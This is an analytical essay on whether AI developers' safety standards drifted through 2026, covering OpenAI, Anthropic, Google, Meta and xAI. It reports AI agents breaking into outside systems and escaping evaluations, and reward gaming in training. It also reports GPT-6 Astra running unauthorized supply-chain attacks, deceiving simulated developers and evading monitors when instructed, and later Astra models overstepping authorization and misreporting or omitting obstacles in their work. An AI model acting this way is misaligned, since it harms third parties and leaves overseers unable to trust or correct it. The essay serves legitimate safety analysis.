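OpenAI had handled another warning better. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, it saw failures that its tests had missed. It paused access to the model and built new tests and monitoring before redeploying it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this episode and came out on 20 July, the day OpenAI found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew that persistent models behaved in unexpected ways, but it had not applied the lesson to its hacking tests.

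The strongest evidence of drift at OpenAI is its decision in February that its framework's protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. Five months later, models skilled at hacking did serious harm from inside the company. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, not a deployment, and that the agents were mainly running a model other than GPT-5.3-Codex. But the critics were right about the danger, and OpenAI's reading of its framework had left it freer to delay protections.

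Anthropic's warnings were about training. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic monitors' correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. This is close to normalization of deviance, because people who see too many alarms learn to discount them.

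Anthropic began tightening its safeguards before any break-in had come to light. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Anthropic's explanation, that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses", is close to the claim that a safety margin can shrink while protections grow. The effort did not cover the evaluations run by outside partners, where Claude broke out.

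In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was very low. METR said it was more confident in this because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during testing in January. METR's statement was accurate because it referred to public use, but the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

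Commercial pressure on testing may have contributed to the break-ins. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers complained that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before release. But their complaint is about checks before release, and the break-ins happened while the companies were running such checks. The incidents are good evidence that protections fell behind the hazard at both companies. They are weaker evidence that either company lowered its standard for internal testing, because neither seems to have had a demanding standard before the incidents.

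### How much a pause after an accident weighs

A company whose agents have just broken into another firm will come under pressure from lawmakers, customers and its own staff to halt some of its work, whatever its standards are. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and Nolan reported that some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. A developer would probably have paused after such an event whether or not its standards were drifting, so OpenAI's two-week pause is very weak evidence about whether its standards were.

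Anthropic's search of its records and its disclosure of what it found are stronger evidence against drift than the pauses that followed. Anthropic had suffered no public accident when it began the search, and the organizations its agents had reached had not complained, so a drifting company could have left the records alone. OpenAI's September pause is also stronger evidence than its August one, because it covered more work and followed an escape that OpenAI had contained, with no known victim. But OpenAI could hardly have treated an escape lightly two months after the Hugging Face incident.

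Neither company paused to comply with a written rule. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which explains some of the restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI said its new approach went beyond the framework. In February, Anthropic had given up its general duty to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's rule for alerts is a small move in that direction, because staff are now supposed to stop work if they cannot explain an alert within 30 minutes, even if the problem has not become public.

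The pauses were expensive, though only the companies know how expensive. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and the monitoring will keep using computing power that could have trained or run models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay mattered more, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing to release the best model. Their position also gave them a reason to look responsible, so the cost is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than it would be for a company without that incentive.

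Outsiders could verify much more about what OpenAI's agents did during one week in July than about the pauses. Nobody independent confirmed which training runs had stopped, or whether the companies had met their own conditions for restarting them. This lack of confirmation is the weakest point of the episode, given how soon OpenAI had to stop again.

The pauses were short, as their purpose required, so whether the tightening lasted depends on what happened to the controls. OpenAI restarted in October under stricter rules than in August, and it expects to "hit pause" again. In November Anthropic postponed a training run, although no new accident had prompted it. In Reason's account, managers relax protections after a quiet period, and by November 2026 neither company had yet had one.

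## OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, August to September 2026

While OpenAI was pausing and restarting its training in late summer 2026, it also had to decide which finished models to release. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, but gave only approved testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. At the end of the month it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work.

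### From doubt to designation

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

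On 1 September OpenAI replaced this precaution with a firm designation. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

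The two High designations described earlier were precautions, but OpenAI based this one on abilities it had seen Astra use. Leaving the model at High would have contradicted the company's definition, so the designation applied the existing standard and did not raise it. In the 25 days before the designation, OpenAI had tightened its controls as a precaution, based on preliminary results.

### What the framework required at Critical

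Under OpenAI's framework, once a model is Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Its safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and before release.

It is doubtful that OpenAI obeyed the halting rule. The April 2025 framework described safeguards for High models but did not specify those for Critical ones, as ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it designated Astra using the 2025 definition. Meanwhile, it stopped the Astra work that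 fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue.

OpenAI's best defence is that the rule only requires it to specify a standard, not to publish it or include it in the framework. The controls it introduced in August could then count as the Critical standard, and development could continue wherever they were in place. This reading is possible, but the rule seems designed to ensure that a standard exists before a model needs it. OpenAI instead wrote its requirements in the four weeks between the first warning and the launch, when it had a product waiting to be released.

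OpenAI was still much stricter than it had been with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when it decided that its duty to guard against misalignment in internal use did not apply. On 18 August it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety research to the new environments first. It encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the duty to protect internal use on "Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Because the card names both conditions, OpenAI could apply the safeguards to Astra without conceding that its critics had been right about the earlier model.

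An older version of the framework might have made the release harder. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". That version rated models after accounting for safeguards, so Astra could still have qualified if OpenAI had argued that the remaining risk was medium or lower. Now OpenAI only has to find the risk "sufficiently" minimized, a finding that is harder to dispute.

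Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team about a month before it had to make its first Critical determination.

### A release with restricted hacking

The standard version of Astra refuses advanced security work, including writing code that proves a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to those abilities and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach is allowed under the framework, where one accepted argument for a safe release is that the people with access can be trusted. Anthropic made a similar division in June between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

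The restrictions address misuse fairly well. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also check the traffic. OpenAI accepted that this would annoy some customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and that tasks sent through the API would simply stop.

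Access rules do much less to prevent harm that a model causes on its own, the other danger OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover. OpenAI tested for this by simulating the evaluation from which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and setting traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

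The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its public release and found a trend in the other direction. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Astra sometimes used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. In some runs it continued even after the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits, and sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

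The institute warned that it had run these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. The figure also counts completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill at hacking rather than a greater willingness to break the rules. Even so, the two sets of results show that OpenAI's traps measured a narrower kind of obedience than its description of Astra suggested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the trap test related to Astra's training and to add that finding no failures did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

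If Astra misbehaves, OpenAI relies on monitors that read its reasoning and actions and stop suspicious work. The system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had not seen Astra do this uninstructed, and the company deserves credit for including the finding in its launch summary.

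The staged release therefore plausibly met the framework's requirement on misuse. OpenAI had weaker support for its claim that it had sufficiently minimized the risk from the model's own behaviour, because an outside body had seen Astra overstep its limits and OpenAI knew its monitors could miss things. The framework sets no number for "sufficiently", so nobody can show that OpenAI broke the rule.

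### The model that failed on behaviour

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release, and other outlets passed on the details. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave false accounts of what it had and had not done more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

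Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes Jain as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", meaning it gave up on hard tasks less often. But training a model to push through obstacles can also teach it to push through limits the user set, and Jain said the right balance was still difficult to find.

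OpenAI unveiled a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time, so it was not withholding the whole generation. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that OpenAI would study what had caused GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models. The training pause of late September did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, and the agent that had escaped that month was a different model.

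Jain's phrase "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, which makes the decision more informative, because a drifting organization tends to settle close calls in favour of launching, as Thiokol and NASA did with the O-rings. But outside experts had little information for judging it. OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, and it withheld this one. Press accounts describe the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra without giving scores or a pass mark. The institute's findings, which concerned GPT-6 Astra, make OpenAI's worry about scope more credible, but they also raise the question of why the same worry did not stop the earlier model.

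OpenAI most likely compares each new model with the last one. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra. Refusing to accept a decline is sensible, but it doesn't show that the earlier model was safe enough.

### The successor in November

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI advertised the new model as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was developed from GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI's stated plans make that likely.

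According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is apparently about this behaviour. Misreporting its work was one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released the new models even though they too were worse than GPT-6 Astra on a measure of honest reporting.

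This need not mean that OpenAI had lowered its standard. Failing to mention an obstacle may be less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much more honest than the withheld model. But if OpenAI has a rule against releasing a model that is worse than the last one, the rule has exceptions. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the scores of all three models on the same tests.

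OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which it partly corrected by making the models refuse more, and showed more signs of being able to tell when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting such results plainly, but argued that the company is losing ground if alignment scores only hold steady, since the tests become more misleading as the models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated High in AI self-improvement, a rating for which its framework requires only security controls.

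### New requirements for release

On the day the Journal reported that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the company proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for it.

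By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, whose alignment matters more once people use it for real work. OpenAI wrote that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

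OpenAI also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In the September escape, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. The new system is a clear improvement, regardless of what anyone judges to be sufficient.

The reviews depend on judgement. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and its announcement named no score that would block a release. OpenAI had also raised its written expectations for model behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company had rewritten its guidelines in October around five values, including honesty and transparency, and had admitted that its current models did not yet fully follow them.

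Outsiders may soon be able to check more, because on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements do not give evaluators the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

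In December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model passed an agreed level of capability. The proposal did not specify who would enforce this.

### Two decisions compared

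| Question | GPT-6 Astra, released with limits | GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it? | OpenAI's own tests, less than three weeks after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents | OpenAI's own tests, about a week after another agent escaped |
| Rule or discretion? | The framework demanded safeguards; OpenAI decided what they were | Discretion; the framework has thresholds for dangerous abilities but none for honesty |
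| What did it cost? | About four weeks of partly halted work, computing for monitors, and interrupted customers | An upgrade, roughly two and a half to seven weeks late |
| Could outsiders check? | The UK institute tested the model; nobody independent confirmed the internal controls | Hardly at all |
| Did it last? | OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and strengthened its safeguards | OpenAI had not released the model by mid-November, but its successor shared one of the faults |

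The limits on GPT-6 Astra are weak evidence against drift. OpenAI had just been through a public failure, and its framework did not allow it to release a Critical model without new protections. Even a drifting company would probably have kept the hacking tools from the general public, since releasing them after the Hugging Face attack would have been reckless and very bad for business. OpenAI's handling of the halting rule is slight evidence of drift, because the company treated the one sentence that could have stopped all work on the model as optional.

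Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against drift than restricting GPT-6 Astra, because no written rule forced OpenAI to do it, the model was more capable than the one on sale, and the failure seems to have been narrow. The limits OpenAI had put on GPT-6 Astra would not have solved this problem, because a model that misreports its work does so even to trustworthy users.

OpenAI may also have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a defective product, and businesses that gave it access to their files would soon complain. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up less than Anthropic did by withholding Mythos Preview. A steady developer seems perhaps twice as likely as a drifting one to have made this decision. That estimate should rise if OpenAI publishes scores showing that GPT-6.2 Astra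 met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, and fall if the two models turn out to have been about equally honest.

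## Tightenings at Google, Meta and xAI

Every tightening described so far came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Critics who speak of erosion usually mean the whole industry, and two companies are a poor sample of it. Google has taken similar precautions but published less about them. Meta says it delayed a product for safety reasons but has not documented the delay. There is no known first-hand confirmation that xAI has withheld a model, delayed one for safety or made a precautionary designation.

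### An early warning from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, fifteen days after OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that tests several hypotheses in parallel. Google calls the thresholds in its safety framework Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, so that its regular tests give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.

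Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. A model reaches the first critical level in this area if it can give someone with few resources significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached that level. Because it could not rule this out, it released the model with additional protections.

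Google based this assessment mainly on the model's general abilities and the judgement of 15 specialists, eight from Google and seven from outside, who worked through attack scenarios with it. They estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of an attack. It also scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. But it could not consistently get a user past all the difficult steps, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4 was similarly mixed.

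The new protections included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, a system that searched past use for signs of misuse, human review of suspicious cases, and the power to disable accounts. Google also wrote a safety case, which its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Compared with the precautionary designations at Anthropic and OpenAI, Google gave outsiders less to check:

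| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of danger | Planning trial with an unprotected model, plus experts | Trend across models, plus experts | Experts, plus general abilities |
| Published figures on how well the protections worked | Block rates and results of a public challenge | Detection rates and number of successful attacks | None in the model card |
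| Security for the weights | New ASL-3 controls | One general paragraph | Unchanged; Google said it already met its own requirement |

Google reasonably kept the details of its attack scenarios secret to prevent misuse, but that didn't justify withholding the share of attacks that got through. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that figure for their own models without giving attackers much help. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had already rated Google's biological and chemical tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's as highly detailed and found none for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

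No accident prompted Google's precaution, which counts in its favour. But two rivals had taken the same step in the previous ten weeks, so Google would have looked careless if it had released Deep Think without it. The precaution is evidence against drift, but weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because Anthropic went first and let outsiders see more.

### A late report and stricter rules

Earlier, in spring 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google published a safety report weeks after the release, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5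 Pro*).

The delay mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded with protections and more frequent tests. Deep Think reached the same threshold, and so did the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a note by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to companies' documents. Each time, Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Google may well have been right, since Deep Think solved only 4 of 12 hard challenges on one of the hacking tests. But if several models in a row set off an alert without a further finding, the alert can become routine, as the O-ring damage did, so the protections Google attaches to it matter more than the alert.

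Google's reporting has since improved, and the company published a separate safety-framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It also tightened the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that version 3.0 would cover more kinds of risk, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists harmful manipulation among them. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its own framework a few months earlier.

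Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two main changes. Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which require it to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches a critical level. These now require much of what it did at its own discretion with Deep Think. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, which had matched the second of RAND's five security levels, by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Anthropic had moved the other way in May 2025, when it excluded the insiders with the most access from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. But Google started from a lower standard, so the two companies' standards may now be closer than these opposite changes suggest.

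Google may have loosened one part of its framework. In 2025 the framework had two critical levels for models that could evade oversight and so undermine human control. The contents page of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the abilities behind those levels, stealth and situational awareness, only as a tracked level. This is probably a weakening, unless Google has a critical level for them elsewhere.

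### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026 Google began to restrict models that were good at hacking. It offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model trained to find and fix software flaws, only to governments and trusted partners, because attackers could also use this "dual-use" technology (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google gave up little by doing this, since defenders were the natural customers for such a product anyway.

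A developer gives up more when it restricts a flagship model. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it first gave the model to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, which is meant to let them strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that Google said it needed a phased release to make such abilities available safely, and that it was still adjusting the model's guardrails in response to early testers. Google was also strengthening protections against cyber and CBRN misuse, and taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for access to models before release.

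Most of the evidence of the danger came from Google itself. Google reported that Argon could find, confirm and fix critical flaws without human help. The security company Wiz used Argon to scan public infrastructure, and according to Google the model found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed. There is no known independent measurement of Argon's hacking ability comparable to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

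On 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that the company would also admit hundreds more partners to the Fairwind Program, whose members get a version without cyber guardrails. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google had evaluated the model for malicious use and misalignment under its framework. Google did not announce what the guardrails had to achieve before the wider release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it went ahead because Argon had met a condition or because the planned two weeks had passed.

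A shortage of computing capacity probably does not explain the wait. Google launched Argon at half its later price and discounted repeated input by 95 percent, which would have encouraged more use. It was also under pressure to move quickly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, and the company dropped that model in September. CNA describes months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind but does not suggest that Google dropped the model for safety reasons, so the cancellation should not count as a tightening.

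Google therefore deserves some credit for not selling Argon to everyone at launch. But Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, while Google named its first paying customers when it announced Argon, so its restriction looks more like a staged launch than a decision to hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities, so a drifting company might have staged its launch just to look responsible. The restriction also did not reduce the risk from internal use, because Google gave its own teams the version without cyber guardrails. It says that monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions and stop the model when needed, but no outsider is known to have checked them.

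### Meta's delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". He wrote that Meta had not asked other companies to do the same first, and that it had acted because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a news story in Telugu, reproduces the English post in full.

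If this is accurate, Meta held a product back for longer than Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. But Zuckerberg gave no dates and did not say what Meta's tests had found or what it fixed during the delay. It is also unclear which product he meant, because Muse is the name of Meta's personal AI agent and part of the name of Muse Spark, the model it released in April. There is no other known first-hand account of the delay.

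Meta had also delayed AI products for other reasons. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed Behemoth, then its planned flagship model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In 2026, Meta repeatedly postponed giving outside developers API access to Muse Spark. The Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs* cites a Reuters report that Meta had no launch date for the API as of 3 June. Miller (2026), in *Meta's Muse Spark Faces API Delays and Developer Challenges*, attributed the delays to bugs and infrastructure problems, but relied on unnamed reports.

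The safety delay may have been a separate one, or Zuckerberg may have described part of the same trouble in more flattering terms. Both accounts could also be true, since a team can fix security flaws and ordinary bugs in the same months. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the original launch date and the safety tests that Muse failed. Until then, the claim is weak evidence, because a company that delayed a product for any reason would benefit from calling it caution, especially during a public argument about whether AI companies were careful enough.

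### The argument against a joint slowdown

Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that the industry does not need a coordinated slowdown. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports his reasoning that people will not use agents that ignore their wishes, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that a company whose model causes harm may be legally liable. He thought each developer could therefore set its own pace. He also recommended outside evaluators, which he said Meta already used in several areas, and pointed to Meta's commitment to spend most of its computing power on serving users instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

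The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports about its work, and weaker when the victims are not customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Liability could cover such cases, but only after the harm and only if the victim can trace it. Organizations also drift despite strong incentives to avoid disaster, as NASA and Thiokol did.

The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* also quotes his complaint that some labs train more advanced models without releasing them. He worries more about a few companies controlling very capable AI than about many people having it. He has a point, since Anthropic's own staff kept using Mythos Preview while the public could not. But wide access would also have given the model to attackers before defenders had fixed the flaws it could find, and in his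 reported remarks he does not explain how he would deal with that.

His refusal matters more now that Meta has caught up. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) argued in October that this ended any hope of an agreed pace, because such an agreement fails if one party does not comply. Meta's progress may also affect Anthropic, whose remaining duty to delay depends on what it knows about its competitors. That duty is less likely to apply when a rival is strong and secretive, so Meta's lack of documentation could make it easier for Anthropic to proceed without delay.

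### Reports without designations at xAI

xAI does publish safety reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) cites the company's risk management framework and considers two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. The card is dated 20 August 2025, although Google had already included Grok 4 in benchmark comparisons as of July. That is the date of the card's latest update, so an earlier version may exist. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, covers CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under a newer framework.

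xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also says the model should refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm, with particular emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. xAI found that putting this policy in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, greatly reduced harmful answers. On a test of harmful tasks for agents, the model complied with 8 to 10 percent of requests. But careful attackers may get around a rule that depends on clear intent by hiding their purpose. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers instead screen for dangerous content, regardless of who asks for it.

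None of this amounts to a tightening, because a developer can report tests and refuse weapons requests without raising its standards. A precautionary designation would have been a natural step for xAI in the summer of 2025. In Google's comparison, Grok 4 outscored OpenAI's o3 by 25.4 to 20.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and OpenAI already considered its models of that generation to be on the cusp of High in biology. But strong general knowledge doesn't necessarily mean skill with pathogens, so Grok 4 may have been safely below any reasonable threshold. xAI may also have strengthened its protections without announcing it. But companies usually publicize decisions that make them look careful, so the lack of an announcement is mild evidence that it didn't.

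## Anthropic postpones a training run and holds back new models, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. It had also paused the release of some new models and limited its staff's use of one. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay, which would make it different from the summer's pauses. But Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and sceptics asked how anyone outside the company could tell that anything had stopped.

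### What Anthropic held back

Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes a law on frontier AI. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that explains the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It put off pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment.

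Some headlines merged this six-week delay with a separate pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic therefore postponed some launches until the classifiers improve, rather than for six weeks. It also delayed full use of one model inside the company.

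| Measure | What Anthropic held back | What carried on | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of the next model's training | Other research and development | Amodei is satisfied with progress on safety and security; he may extend the delay in January |
| Release pause | General release of some new frontier models | Sales of existing models, including two released on 9 November | Better misuse classifiers |
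| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Limited use and testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and safety research with the same model | 14 days after training |

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A reorganization like this is harder to fake than a change of date, because the people who moved know whether their old work stopped. Some of them came from the pretraining team, which fits the claim that Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run.

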